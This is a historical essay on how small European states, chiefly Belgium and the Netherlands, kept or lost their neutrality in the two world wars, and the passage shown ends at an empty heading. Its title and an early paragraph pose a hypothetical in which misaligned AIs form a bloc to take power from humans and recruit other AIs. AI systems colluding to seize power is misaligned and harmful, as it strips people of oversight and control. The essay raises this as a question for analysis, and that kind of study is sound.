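# Neutrality of small European states in the world wars, and whether misaligned AIs would also sit out a conflict

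## What neutrality meant and what else a weak state could do

Neutrality is the legal status and policy of taking no part in a war between others and treating both sides by the same rules. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland all chose it when war broke out in 1914 and again in 1939. All were small trading countries within reach of Germany, and none wanted to join either coalition. Germany invaded in four of these ten cases: Belgium in both wars, and the Netherlands and Norway in the second. It invaded Sweden and Switzerland in neither war.

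| Country | War | Invaded? | Date of invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | First | Yes | 4 August 1914 |
| Netherlands | First | No | – |
| Norway | First | No | – |
| Sweden | First | No | – |
| Switzerland | First | No | – |
| Belgium | Second | Yes | 10 May 1940 |
| Netherlands | Second | Yes | 10 May 1940 |
| Norway | Second | Yes | 9 April 1940 |
| Sweden | Second | No | – |
| Switzerland | Second | No | – |

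Misaligned AIs are AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would not accept. If some of them formed a bloc to take power from humans and invited others to join, would the others accept, help the humans, or stay out? Weak states near a great-power war faced a roughly similar choice, so what they did is some evidence of what weaker parties tend to do in a dangerous conflict, though how much weight it deserves is disputed.

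### How many states stayed out

Five countries make a small sample, and historians count the larger group in different ways, though the count for the end of the first war is clear. *Neutrality*, an encyclopedia article by Kruizinga (2016), lists six European states that were still neutral on the day of the armistice, 11 November 1918: Norway, Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Spain.

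The number of European states that began the war neutral in 1914 depends on which ones are counted. Excluding microstates such as Liechtenstein and San Marino, there were fifteen, of which six stayed neutral throughout. The fifteen include Belgium and Luxembourg, which were neutral by treaty but under German attack by 4 August, and seven states that stood aside only at first: Italy, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Portugal, Albania and the Ottoman Empire. A stricter count would drop Portugal, which never formally declared neutrality, and the Ottoman Empire, which had signed a secret alliance with Germany on 2 August, leaving six of thirteen.

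Most of the states that began the First World War as neutrals gave up neutrality by taking a side, formally or informally, rather than losing it through invasion. Kruizinga attributes this to ruling elites who thought that only fighting, or a seat at the peace conference, would get them what they wanted. Italy's interventionists, for example, argued in 1915 that Italy could unite all Italians only by taking the remaining territories by force. Belgium and Albania, by contrast, were invaded because the warring states judged that the strategic gain outweighed the disadvantages.

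In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book of essays on the neutrals of 1939–1945, Wylie counts "some twenty-two" European states that opted for neutrality in the late summer of 1939, of which only five avoided the war. The count comes to twenty-two if it leaves out the microstates and the Soviet Union but includes Iceland, then in a union with Denmark, and Italy, which did not call itself neutral. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, gives "dozens" at the start and six at the end: Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey. "Dozens" must be loose, since Europe had little more than thirty sovereign states in 1939, including every microstate. The extra survivor is probably Turkey, which stayed out of the fighting but declared war on Germany in February 1945. On the fuller counts, about two in five neutrals kept out of the first war and fewer than one in four kept out of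 the second.

States also counted as having kept out of the wars even when belligerents interfered with them. In the first war, belligerents requisitioned and torpedoed neutral ships, seized their cargoes and rationed supplies to neutral firms. In the second, foreign military aircraft repeatedly crossed the territory of most neutrals. Wylie reports that by the middle of 1943 the Allies had blacklisted well over a thousand companies in each of Portugal, Spain and Switzerland for working with the Axis.

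### Balancing, bandwagoning, hiding and free-riding

Neutrality was one of several options. Political scientists have argued most about two others, balancing and bandwagoning. Balancing means allying or arming against the stronger or more threatening side, and bandwagoning means joining that side. Poland balanced in the spring of 1939 when it accepted a British guarantee against Germany. Italy bandwagoned in June 1940 when it declared war on France, which Germany had already largely defeated.

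The phrase "stronger or more threatening" in those definitions hides a dispute that Schweller (1994) describes in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. Kenneth Waltz, who brought the term "bandwagoning" into the study of alliances, defined it by power, so a state balances if it joins the weaker coalition and bandwagons if it joins the stronger. Stephen Walt replaced power with threat, which he judged by a state's total resources, its nearness, its capacity to attack and how aggressive its intentions look. For Walt, a state bandwagons when it lines up with "the source of danger". The two measures give different results whenever the strongest power is distant or seems harmless.

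Schweller objects that defining bandwagoning as giving in to a threat leads scholars to study only frightened states and miss those that join a winner for a share of the winnings. Italy in 1940, for example, was not chiefly seeking safety from Germany. He prefers to call submission under pressure "capitulation" and to keep "bandwagoning" for joining more or less willingly, usually for gain. He also describes an intermediate case, where neither side is especially menacing but a state caught between them joins the stronger one because it expects the losers to suffer. The distinction seems right, and it matters particularly for weak states, because one may join out of fear while its neighbour joins for gain.

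The historian Paul Schroeder uses "hiding" to mean avoiding a threat by staying neutral, withdrawing or keeping a low profile. Denmark, which shared a land border with Germany and had lost a war to Prussia and Austria fifty years earlier, hid in 1914 by declaring itself neutral, and it stayed neutral until the armistice. Schroeder used the idea in a survey of three centuries of European diplomacy to attack the view that states normally balance. In *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder 1995), an exchange of letters about that survey, his critics Colin and Miriam Elman do not deny that states hide. They treat hiding as one more rational way to seek survival, typical of the weakest states, which choose it because they lack the means for anything else.

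Hiding works only if stronger parties consent to it. The old example is Melos, an island that stayed neutral at the start of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. Melos had done nothing to Athens, but Athens came to think that it might one day side with Sparta, and that its position would then matter. The Melians asked whether they could remain neutral. According to Thucydides, as retold in *Realism, Small States and Neutrality* (Simpson, 2018), the Athenians refused, besieged the island, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

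Free-riding means leaving others to fight when one would benefit from the outcome. Political scientists often call it buck-passing, and their standard case is Britain and France in the 1930s. When German troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Hitler. Some leaders in both countries also hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check, or fight each other to exhaustion. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two reasons for buck-passing. A state may want to avoid a burden that another state will take on, or it may expect to be relatively stronger after the war has weakened the others.

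Hiders and free-riders can look identical from the outside because neither fights. But a free-rider cares who wins and relies on others to secure that outcome, while a hider mainly wants the war to pass it by. Real governments mixed the two motives, and historians often cannot separate them, which is partly why the neutrals of the Second World War have had such a bad reputation. Wylie notes that writers have tended to portray them either as immoral free-riders or as simpletons who thought that repeating the word "neutral" would protect them.

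A state could also take a position between neutrality and war as a non-belligerent, staying out of the fighting but openly favouring one side. Mussolini popularised the term in September 1939 to describe Italy, which was allied with Germany but not ready to fight. It also fits the United States after March 1941, when Congress passed the Lend-Lease law to arm Germany's enemies. A non-belligerent had no clear legal rights, so its safety depended on whether the side it disfavoured thought the matter worth a quarrel. Non-belligerents sometimes fared better than states that observed neutrality properly. After the summer of 1940, Britain let Spain, which leaned towards the Axis, build up two and a half months' supply of blockaded goods, while it limited neutral Switzerland and Sweden to two months' supply.

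### The rules of 1907

States that chose strict neutrality could appeal to international law. In October 1907 a peace conference at The Hague set out the rights and duties of neutrals in two treaties. *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907) covers war on land, and its first article states that "The territory of neutral Powers is inviolable." Article 2 forbids belligerents "to move troops or convoys" of munitions or supplies across that territory, and Article 5 says the neutral "must not allow" them to do so. A neutral that fights to stop them remains neutral, because under Article 10 resisting a violation, "even by force", does not count as a hostile act.

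Other articles cover soldiers who end up on neutral soil anyway, for instance in retreat. The neutral state must intern them, which means holding them so that they cannot return to the fighting, "as far as possible, at a distance from the theatre of war". Escaped prisoners of war go free. Trains carrying the wounded may pass if they carry no troops or war material.

The convention is loose on trade. Under Article 7 a neutral is "not called upon to prevent the export or transport" of arms, or of anything else an army could use, on behalf of either side. Wylie summarises this as a right to trade in goods "of a non-military character", which is narrower than the text. A government may restrict such trade, but Article 9 requires any restriction to apply impartially to both belligerents. An impartial rule can still affect the two sides unequally, since an export ban does the most harm to the side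 that was buying.

Article 7 appears to conflict with Article 2. Transit, the passage of a belligerent's troops or war goods through neutral territory, is plainly unlawful for troops. It is also unlawful for a convoy of shells under military control, but a commercial shipment of the same shells seems to be allowed. The articles are consistent if the legality of transit depends on who runs the movement, and a belligerent that wanted to send war goods by rail through a neutral country had good reason to test the limits of that distinction.

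The companion treaty, *Hague Convention (XIII) on Neutral Powers in Naval War, 1907* (1907), is less strict. Belligerents still may not fight in neutral waters or use neutral ports as bases. Unless local law sets other limits, their warships may stay only twenty-four hours, with no more than three from one side in a port at once, and they may take on enough fuel to reach the nearest port at home. But the "mere passage" of warships through a neutral's territorial waters does not compromise its neutrality, while the movement of troops across its land does. At sea, the neutral must also provide only "such surveillance as the means at its disposal allow". The land convention's rule about troops has no such qualification.

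Both treaties applied only if every belligerent was a party to them, and Britain and Italy ratified neither. Read literally, the land convention bound no one once Britain entered the war in August 1914. This mattered less than it might seem, because the conventions largely restated customs that governments already accepted, and governments kept arguing in their terms.

### Why the duties bound as tightly as the rights protected

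As Kruizinga explains, a neutral state's right to inviolable territory carried a duty to halt foreign troops. If a neutral lying between two countries at war let one army march through, that army could attack its enemy across a lightly guarded border. The neutral would have helped one side, whether it meant to or not. Each belligerent could therefore leave the neutral alone only so long as it trusted the neutral to keep the other one out.

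So a neutral could fail in its duty through weakness alone. It needed an army to protect its legal position as well as its safety, and the normal form of the policy was armed neutrality, backed by forces meant to deter invasion. It also had to prepare alone, because arranging in peacetime for one great power to come to its aid would have given the other reason to doubt its neutrality. One of the principles of neutrality that Simpson lists is that a state abstain from any policy that might draw it into war. Any outside help would therefore have to be improvised after an attack began.

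Nobody had settled how much border policing neutrality required, so the belligerents judged for themselves. Germany took advantage of this in September 1939, announcing three days into the war that it would respect neutrality only where governments adequately defended their airspace. Wylie observes that none of the neutrals had the equipment for a credible air defence, so all of them were in breach of the German standard from the first week. After France fell in June 1940, the demands extended to matters the Hague rules did not cover, such as the tone of newspapers.

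### Three legal footings

The five countries were neutral on different terms. In 1914, an 1839 treaty still required Belgium to be neutral, and Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia had guaranteed that neutrality. Belgium had no right to give it up alone. This arrangement did not survive the First World War, and in 1939 Belgium was neutral by its own government's choice.

Switzerland's neutrality was permanent, so it applied in peacetime and in all future wars. Simpson treats it as a status the Swiss adopted voluntarily in 1815, while Kruizinga lists Switzerland among the states that others had neutralised. Both descriptions are partly right, since the Swiss wanted the status and the great powers recognised it in the settlement after Napoleon.

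The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway were neutral as a matter of policy. No treaty required it, and their cabinets could have dropped it at any time, as Italy's did in 1915. But by 1914 Dutch and Swedish neutrality had lasted long enough to become part of how people in those countries thought of themselves, which made it harder to drop politically than legally.

The strength of a state's legal basis for neutrality did not predict whether it would be invaded. In 1914 Belgium had the firmest guarantee of the five and was the only one Germany attacked, while the three countries whose neutrality rested only on their own policy were spared.

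## Belgium: a guaranteed neutral invaded in both wars

Belgians rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830, and the great powers accepted their independence on condition that the new state stayed neutral and served as a buffer north of France. The Dutch king rejected the early terms and sent in his army, and the final treaties were not signed until 19 April 1839. According to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1914), Article VII of an annex made Belgium "an independent and perpetually neutral State", and Article I of the main treaty placed that annex under the guarantee of the five great powers.

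### What the guarantors owed

Neither article specifies what a guarantor had to do if someone attacked Belgium. Anckaer (2014), in *Dangerous Opportunities*, a study of Belgian neutrality during the Crimean War, argues that the powers deliberately left this vague because they did not want to commit themselves for all future circumstances. If the duty was purely collective, the guarantors were obliged to act only together, so an invasion by one of them would release the rest. If it was "joint and several", each owed help even when the others refused. Palo (2000), in *The Question of Neutrality and Belgium's Security Dilemma*, reports that Belgian diplomats had adopted the "joint and several" reading by the late 1840s. British officials long doubted this reading, but by the July 1914 crisis the Foreign Office's lawyers had come to treat the guarantee as binding.

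The guarantee had one earlier test, when France and Prussia went to war in 1870. The Lonsdale Battalion, a history site, quotes the British prime minister, William Gladstone, denying that "the simple fact of the existence of a guarantee" settled what Britain must do. He preferred new promises, and in the *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, published in The London Gazette, Britain undertook to defend Belgium alongside France if the German side violated Belgian neutrality, without joining the rest of the war. A matching treaty with Prussia covered a French violation. Palo thinks both armies kept out of Belgium because their fear of alienating Britain outweighed any gain from crossing it, and he doubts that the old guarantee deterred anyone by itself.

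By 1914 the gain looked much larger. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and its general staff wanted to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could deploy its full strength. France had lined the common border with forts from Verdun to Belfort, and the way round them was through Belgium. Because the German staff had decided to leave the Netherlands alone, its two northernmost armies, more than half a million men, had to pass between the Dutch border and the wooded hills of the Ardennes. Liège stood in that gap, with its ring of forts, its bridges over the Meuse and the main railway from Germany to Brussels and on towards Paris. An army of that size could not feed itself or supply its guns far from a working railway, so Germany needed the lines, bridges and tunnels intact in the first days.

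### The ultimatum of 2 August 1914

At the end of July Britain asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France said it would, provided no other power violated it, and the German foreign minister replied that he could not answer. At seven in the evening on Sunday 2 August, the German minister in Brussels delivered a note that gave Belgium twelve hours to reply. The Belgian Government's *Miscellaneous. No. 12 (1914)*, a collection of diplomatic papers published in London that October, contains the note and related correspondence.

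In *The German Request for Free Passage through Belgium* (1914), the German Government claimed to have reliable information that French forces meant to march through Belgium along the Meuse. It said that it feared Belgium could not stop them without help, and that Germany therefore had to enter first in self-defence. The chief of the German general staff had drafted the note on 26 July, before France mobilised, so the supposed French march was a pretext.

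Germany asked for "friendly neutrality", which meant free passage for its troops. In return, it promised to guarantee Belgium's independence and possessions in full at the peace, and to leave once the war was over. It would also buy its supplies for cash and pay for any damage. But if Belgium resisted from the Meuse forts, or destroyed "railways, roads, tunnels, or other similar works", Germany would treat it as an enemy and leave their future relations to "the decision of arms". The German timetable depended mainly on getting past those forts and finding those transport routes intact.

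Granting passage would have ended Belgium's neutrality under the Hague rules and made it, at best, a non-belligerent.

The Belgian cabinet sat through the night with King Albert and replied at seven the next morning. It noted that France had formally promised on 1 August to respect Belgian territory, and said that Belgium would fight the French too if they broke that promise. Prussia had itself guaranteed Belgian neutrality in 1839. The cabinet wrote that no strategic interest could justify breaking the law, and that accepting Germany's demands would "sacrifice the honour of the nation" and betray Belgium's duty to Europe.

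The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament on 4 August that the invasion was contrary to international law. He promised reparation for "the wrong which we are thus doing" once Germany had reached its military goal.

### Whether Belgium could have let the army through

Much of the Belgian reply is about honour, and it understates the practical case for giving way. The Belgian field army numbered about 117,000 and could delay the invaders but not stop them. Luxembourg, another guaranteed neutral, did no more than protest when German troops arrived on 2 August. Germany occupied it for the rest of the war but left its government in place, and its people escaped the mass shootings that followed in Belgium. Some Belgians had also questioned whether their country should stay neutral in all circumstances. The blog Munitions of the Mind describes a Belgian who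 argued in 1911 that neutrality was only a means to independence, and that the country could reinterpret it if the two ever conflicted. By that reasoning, Belgium might have let the Germans through in order to preserve the state.

Letting German troops through would probably not have kept the war out of Belgium. The French had warned that they might have to "modify their attitude" if another power violated Belgian neutrality, so French troops would have come in to meet the Germans, and Belgium would have become a battlefield with no claim on anyone's help. Help under the guarantee depended on Belgium fighting first. The French minister in Brussels said on 3 August that, unless Belgium appealed for aid, France would probably wait until Belgium had offered real resistance. Britain also expected Belgium to resist "with all the means at her disposal".

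Belgium also had little reason to trust the German offer. Germany's foreign minister had assured a parliamentary committee in April 1913 that his country would respect the treaties on Belgium, and now it was breaking them. If Germany won, nobody could make it leave. In September 1914 Bethmann Hollweg approved a programme of war aims that would have made Belgium a vassal state. Belgium had resisted by then, so the programme is imperfect evidence of how he would have treated a compliant neighbour. Germany repeated its offer on 9 August, after taking the city of Liège, and Belgium refused again. On balance the refusal seems right even on selfish grounds, mainly because of what France and Britain would have done.

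### What the guarantee achieved and what occupation cost

On 3 August the Belgian cabinet decided not to appeal to the country's guarantors yet, since no act of war had occurred, and King Albert asked Britain only for diplomatic support. German troops crossed the border at Gemmenich on the morning of 4 August. Belgium then asked Britain, France and Russia for military help, and all three agreed. Britain's ultimatum to Germany expired at midnight, and Britain was at war.

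It is hard to say how much the treaty itself influenced Britain's decision to fight. In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador, Page (1914), reported that Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had talked of German designs as well as treaty obligations. Grey said that if Germany took Belgium, the Netherlands would follow, and then Denmark. Britain might have fought for France anyway. But the invasion united a divided cabinet and won over public opinion, so Britain at least entered the war sooner and more wholeheartedly.

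Palo recounts that some Belgian statesmen thought the system of 1839 had worked, because the guarantors came to Belgium's rescue and the country was free again in 1918. In February 1916 Britain, France and Russia had also promised Belgium a place at the peace conference, full independence and reparations. Critics of this view replied that the guarantee had made Belgians complacent about defence. Palo attributes the army's weakness more to party politics, and thinks Catholic dislike of the military, Liberal thrift and Socialist hostility would have held the army back under any treaty.

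If the guarantee worked, it worked as a promise of eventual rescue, and Belgium suffered heavily before the rescue came. German troops killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months, mostly in reprisal for sniping that had rarely happened, and burned much of the university town of Louvain. On 25 August, the German Second Army announced in Namur that it would take ten hostages from each street and shoot them if anyone there attacked its soldiers. Over four years of occupation, Germany stripped factories and deported some 120,000 workers to forced labour, while much of the population lived on food that an American-led relief commission shipped in. About 40,000 Belgian soldiers died.

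### From a French accord to independence

After the German invasion of 1914, Belgium sought security through agreements with other powers instead of neutrality. In 1920 its general staff agreed with the French on how their armies would cooperate against another unprovoked German attack. *The International Situation of Belgium Before the Conflict*, part of the Belgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' wartime account, describes this accord as technical. Belgium sought a similar arrangement with Britain but failed to get one. At Locarno in 1925 it took on a larger burden, promising to help France against a German attack and Germany against a French one. The ministry calls this role out of proportion to the strength of a small state, although the risk seemed theoretical at the time.

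France and Belgium ended their accord on 6 March 1936. The next day German troops occupied the Rhineland, the zone bordering Belgium that the peace treaty had closed to them, and no one forced them out. Many Dutch-speaking Belgians already disliked their country's ties to France, and France's new pact with the Soviet Union worried others. Time's *Nobody's Satellite* quotes a Brussels newspaper's relief at escaping a war "fought for the benefit of the Soviets".

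On 14 October 1936, Albert's son, Leopold III, urged his ministers to change policy. In the text the Belgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs later printed as *Speech by the King to the Council of Ministers* (1936), he argued that even a purely defensive alliance would fail, because the blow "would come first" and Belgium would have to meet it alone. An ally might ensure final victory, but by then the fighting would have devastated the country worse than in 1914–1918. Belgium should therefore, he said, arm heavily enough to dissuade any neighbour from using its territory, and otherwise keep out of its neighbours' quarrels. He cited the Netherlands and Switzerland as examples.

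The speech also had a domestic purpose. Parliament was resisting longer military service, partly from fear that the army would end up fighting for France, and the ministry presents the new policy as the way to get the bill through. This worked, and a law of early 1937 raised service to seventeen months. Butler's *Belgium Deserts its Wife* treats the shift as one of the first signs of a wider loss of hope in collective security among smaller European states.

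The powers accepted the policy on generous terms. On 24 April 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its Locarno duties but kept their own promise to defend it. Belgium had committed itself to resist any invader and to let no one use its land or airspace as a passage. On 13 October Germany promised never to violate Belgian territory unless Belgium joined military action against Germany. Belgium called its position "independence" to distinguish it from the neutrality that others had imposed in 1839, but in September 1939 it declared ordinary neutrality. A week earlier, the German ambassador had renewed his country's promise to Leopold. Three months before that, Hitler had said that "declarations of neutrality must be ignored" (quoted in Wight and Yost, 2023, *Switzerland, the Low Countries, and Scandinavia in The World in March 1939*).

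French and British commanders wanted staff talks to plan how to help. Belgium refused formal talks before an attack, although it let some information pass discreetly through military attachés. It had reason to be careful. 1914-1918-Online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Belgium)* (2019) explains that before 1914 Belgium kept military conversations secret and non-committal so that nobody could accuse it of violating its neutrality. Germany found records of talks with a British officer in Brussels anyway and used them to claim that Belgium had never been neutral.

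### The Mechelen papers

An early warning came on 9 October 1939, when a Dutch attaché in Berlin told the Belgian embassy that the German staff was studying a march through Belgium. Vanwelkenhuyzen (2021), in *Extrait du Bulletin : Long prologue catastrophe 10 mai 1940*, identifies the attaché's source as an officer in German military intelligence. The Belgians, who did not know this, took the warning seriously but could not tell whether the Germans had planted it.

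Better evidence came from a German courier plane that got lost in fog on 10 January 1940 and made a forced landing near Mechelen-sur-Meuse in eastern Belgium. One of the two officers aboard tried twice to burn the papers he was carrying. The second time, he threw them into a lit stove while being questioned, and a Belgian officer pulled them out about three-quarters burned. According to the Belgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Belgium and the European Conflict*, the remains contained instructions to a German air fleet for an offensive across Belgium from the Moselle to the North Sea. The German Sixth Army was to destroy the Belgian army, with its main attack near Maastricht, while airborne troops landed between the Sambre and the Meuse. The Evening Star's *Invasion of Belgium* (1940), a newspaper report from New Zealand, also lists a survey of weak points and psychological files on Belgian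 corps commanders, which seems a lot to recover from charred fragments.

Belgium dismissed the idea of a trick, warned the French, British and Dutch, and put its army on alert for several days. It did not let the Allies in. When the chief of the Belgian general staff ordered the barriers on the French border opened so that they could enter quickly, the king's circle had the order reversed, and the general lost his post.

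The attack did not come that month. According to HistoryNet, the crash led Hitler to change his plan, though some of his generals had pressed for a different one since the autumn, and bad weather also played a part. By late February the main thrust had moved south, to the Ardennes. The captured papers had pointed to central Belgium, where the Allies already intended to send many of their best troops. HistoryNet puts much of the blame for what followed on the French high command, which did not adapt its plans.

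### The eighteen days

By May 1940 Belgium had mobilised 600,000 to 650,000 men, nearly half of its men between twenty and forty. They formed twenty infantry divisions, a motorised brigade and a cavalry corps, with only a handful of modern fighter aircraft. Their forward line followed the Albert Canal and the Meuse from Antwerp through Liège to Namur. It was strong, but it ran for over 200 kilometres and was too far from France for Allied help to arrive in time. The army planned to delay the Germans there and then fall back to the shorter K.W. line, which ran through Louvain and Wavre, though this meant giving up half the country at the outset. It expected French and British troops to join it on the third day.

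Germany attacked on 10 May. Fewer than ninety engineers landed in gliders on top of Eben-Emael, the fort that covered the canal crossings, while paratroopers and other glider troops captured two of the three nearby bridges intact. The fort's garrison surrendered the next day. The canal line had broken almost at once, so the Belgians withdrew to the K.W. line, where the Allies joined them. But on 13 May the main German force, which had come through the Ardennes, crossed the Meuse at Sedan in France. A week later its tanks reached the Channel and cut off every army in Belgium. The Belgians made a last stand on the river Lys before Leopold surrendered on 28 May.

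About 6,000 Belgian soldiers died in those eighteen days and more than 15,000 were wounded. Germany took about 200,000 prisoners and kept about 65,000 of them until 1945. During the second occupation, which lasted over four years, Germany deported about 25,000 Jews from Belgium and murdered most of them.

### Whether leaving the French alliance made things worse

Critics of the policy of independence can point to how the battle went. Allied troops had to hurry into positions they had not been able to prepare, and near Gembloux the French found that the anti-tank barrier they were relying on was incomplete and partly in the wrong place. In the Ardennes, Belgian light troops blocked the roads and then withdrew northwards with little coordination with the French cavalry, although those roads led to Sedan. Had the Allies been in place beforehand, they might have held the canal line, and Belgium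 would not have had to give up half its territory. Paul-Henri Spaak, foreign minister before and during the war and a leading author of the policy, seems to have changed his mind. The Egmont Institute (2013) describes "a very different Spaak" by December 1944, when he presented parliament with a plan for a new security order.

Leopold's defenders can answer that the alliance with France offered little protection by then. France had not acted when Germany remilitarized the Rhineland, and it did little for Poland in September 1939. An allied Belgium would probably have been at war from that month, without the eight months it used to train and dig in. It might also have had a smaller army, since the promise to stay out of French quarrels had helped win the vote for longer military service. The decisive defeat of the campaign was a French one, at Sedan in France. The German plan relied on drawing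 the Allies into Belgium, so closer cooperation could have sent even more of them into the trap.

The defenders have the stronger argument, that Germany would have invaded anyway. Hitler wanted to defeat France, Belgium was on the way, and a Franco-Belgian accord would hardly have changed that. Palo argues similarly that in 1914 only a joint strategy with France or Britain could have prevented the invasion, and that few Belgians wanted one.

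Belgium's refusal to hold staff talks is harder to defend. Its plan assumed that foreign armies would arrive on the third day, yet Belgium would not formally discuss their routes or positions with them. The refusal was meant to deny Germany a pretext, but in May 1940 Germany still accused Belgium of favouring the Allies.

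## The Netherlands: spared in 1914, overrun in 1940

The Netherlands stayed out of the First World War but was defeated in five days in the Second. In 1914 it had about 6.5 million people, a large colony in the East Indies (now Indonesia) and the port of Rotterdam, which linked Germany's industrial heartland with its overseas trading partners. The Dutch government had declared neutrality in every European war since 1839.

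### Why Germany went round in 1914

An early version of the German war plan sent part of the army across southern Limburg, the strip of Dutch territory between Belgium and Germany. This route would have given the invaders Dutch as well as Belgian railways, and more room than the gap at Liège. By about 1908 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had dropped the crossing. He hoped that a neutral Netherlands would be a "windpipe" through which Germany could "breathe" (Abbenhuis, 2017, *Foreign Policy (The Netherlands)*). If Britain blockaded the German coast, neutral ships could still unload at Rotterdam, and barges could take the cargo up the Rhine. According to the encyclopedia article *The Netherlands* (Kruizinga, Moeyes and Klinkert, 2014), these benefits seemed to outweigh the use of the southern Dutch railways.

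Dutch neutrality also protected the German flank, because as long as the Dutch kept everyone out, no British army could land on their coast and attack the German supply lines in Belgium.

Britain also had reasons to leave the Dutch alone. In 1914 it considered attacking through the mouth of the Scheldt, the river that leads through Dutch territory to Antwerp. But a landing would have brought the German army in from the other side, and Britain preferred a neutral Netherlands to one occupied by Germany. Invading a neutral country would also have contradicted Britain's stated reason for going to war, which was to protect Belgium's neutrality.

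### The mobilisation of 31 July

The Dutch government knew nothing of the German decision. Before the war it had spent 20 to 30 per cent of its budget on defence, partly to show that it did not see neutrality as a cheap option. If a great power attacked, the field army would fall back behind the New Holland Waterline, a belt of land that engineers could flood to protect the main western cities. The last refuge was Amsterdam, inside a ring of forty-two forts. The planners thought they could hold out for six months at most, and counted on another power coming to the country's rescue by then.

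On 25 July 1914 a former Dutch officer in Cologne telegraphed a warning of war to the general staff, and its chief, General C.J. Snijders, came back from holiday. He believed the army could deter an invader only if it mobilised before the surrounding great powers did. The next day troops began preparing bridges for demolition and land for flooding. The government ordered general mobilisation on 31 July, a day ahead of Germany. The Dutch could put about 200,000 men in the field. On 2 August Germany announced that it would respect Dutch neutrality.

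Snijders regarded deterrence as the main pillar of Dutch neutrality, and after the war most Dutch politicians agreed that the army had kept the Germans out. But Moltke had decided to bypass the country years before Snijders mobilised the army. Kruizinga and colleagues call the politicians' claim "at best a gross simplification". They give more weight to interests the two warring sides shared. Each wanted to keep the other off the Dutch coast or away from its flank, and neither wanted a longer front through wet, muddy country. Abbenhuis adds that Germany's motive changed over time. By 1916 and 1917 the blockade had removed much of the economic benefit of Dutch neutrality, but by then Germany was in no position to open another front.

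The army may still have helped to preserve Dutch neutrality. Germany was relying on the Dutch to keep Britain out, so the troops may have mattered more as a deterrent to a British invasion than to a German one. In the preface to Abbenhuis (2006), *The Art of Staying Neutral*, Piet de Rooij credits a great military effort, skilled diplomacy, political wisdom "and a bit of luck". The belligerents' interests seem to have been the main reason the Netherlands was spared, with the army making it safe for them to act on those interests.

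German troops passed very close to the border, and perhaps crossed it. Kruizinga and colleagues write that they never did, but local people reported that a German unit had marched over Dutch ground near Vaals in the first days of the invasion, and that Dutch guards had not detained it. Abbenhuis leaves the question open but finds the case for a crossing compelling, and credits it to an earlier book by Moeyes, one of Kruizinga's two co-authors on the article that denies any crossing. The Dutch and German governments both denied the incident at the time. The Allies publicised it, and it was still causing trouble between the Netherlands and the Allied governments in 1932.

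The Dutch enforced their neutrality strictly in ways that hurt Belgium. On 4 August they closed the Scheldt to foreign warships bound for Antwerp. The river was the only route by which outside help could reach the city, the last Belgian stronghold. When Antwerp fell in October, some 30,000 Belgian soldiers fled into the Netherlands, and the Dutch interned them for the rest of the war. More than 700,000 civilians also fled there, but most went home within weeks.

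### The Netherlands Oversea Trust

Britain also saw that Germany could import goods through the neutral Netherlands, which Moltke had called Germany's windpipe. Soon after war broke out, the British navy began stopping ships bound for Dutch ports and seizing contraband, meaning goods of use in war, which by then included grain. Britain would let cargoes through if the Dutch government promised that they would not go on to Germany.

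The Dutch government could not lawfully ban transit to Germany at Britain's request. A ban would have broken the Hague rule of impartiality, and an 1868 convention on Rhine shipping required the Netherlands to let goods move freely along the river except in extreme emergency. But the country could not feed itself without imports. On 17 August 1914 the trade minister, M.W.F. Treub, warned that stocks would run out in twenty days. He set up a state monopoly to buy grain and assured Britain that the Dutch would eat all of it. Germany tolerated this because the alternative was famine, but warned the Dutch to go no further.

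Treub then proposed that a private company give the assurances instead. The foreign minister, John Loudon, agreed on condition that the company had no explicit ties to the state. Francis Oppenheimer, the British commercial attaché in The Hague, liked the scheme but wanted the government involved, since a promise from businessmen might be worth little. In December 1914 Loudon and Oppenheimer signed a secret agreement in which the Dutch government vouched only for the "standing and good faith" of the company's directors, wording vague enough for each side to interpret as it needed.

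The Netherlands Oversea Trust Company, or NOT, opened in January 1915. A Dutch merchant who wanted contraband goods from overseas signed a contract with the company promising not to re-export them to Germany. The company then guaranteed this to Britain, and the British navy let the cargo pass. Dutch overseas trade revived without the state formally restricting it.

The arrangement gave Britain a good deal of power over the company. In March 1915 the Allies extended their ban from contraband to all German trade, so the NOT had to renegotiate. It gave way because its directors feared delays to shipping or a blockade of the Netherlands itself, and because some of their own money was at stake. In compensation, Germany could buy Dutch food and send certain contraband goods across Dutch territory to occupied Belgium if only civilians were to use them. From the summer of 1916 the Dutch government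 divided farm exports equally between Britain and Germany.

The Dutch technically stayed neutral by having someone outside the government carry out an unneutral act. Both belligerents must have known this was a fiction, but an open breach would have forced Germany to respond, and Germany still wanted Dutch food.

### The Easter Alarm of 1916

On 29 March 1916 the German foreign minister told the Dutch envoy in Berlin that Germany had information about an imminent British attack on Zeeland, the province around the mouth of the Scheldt. The British could have used Zeeland to threaten the German hold on the Belgian coast. The minister said that Germany valued Dutch neutrality highly but would do whatever it thought necessary to protect its interests.

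Although the Dutch had no evidence of any British plan, they cancelled all leave just before the Easter holiday, which enlarged the army by a tenth overnight. On 1 April they told the Allied governments that they were strengthening their defences against a possible Allied threat. The next day Berlin told them that its intelligence had been false. The government never told parliament or the public, partly because it wanted them to accept unpopular military measures in future.

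The Germans may or may not have believed their own report, but they had learned that the Dutch would man the coast at a day's notice. Kruizinga and colleagues see this as a loss of sovereignty, since the Dutch army had moved in response to a German request that came without evidence. But if the Dutch had first asked for proof, Germany might have concluded that it had to guard Zeeland itself. The Dutch army's commanders knew it could not stop an invasion by either side, so its value depended on such displays of readiness.

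### Ships, sand and gravel

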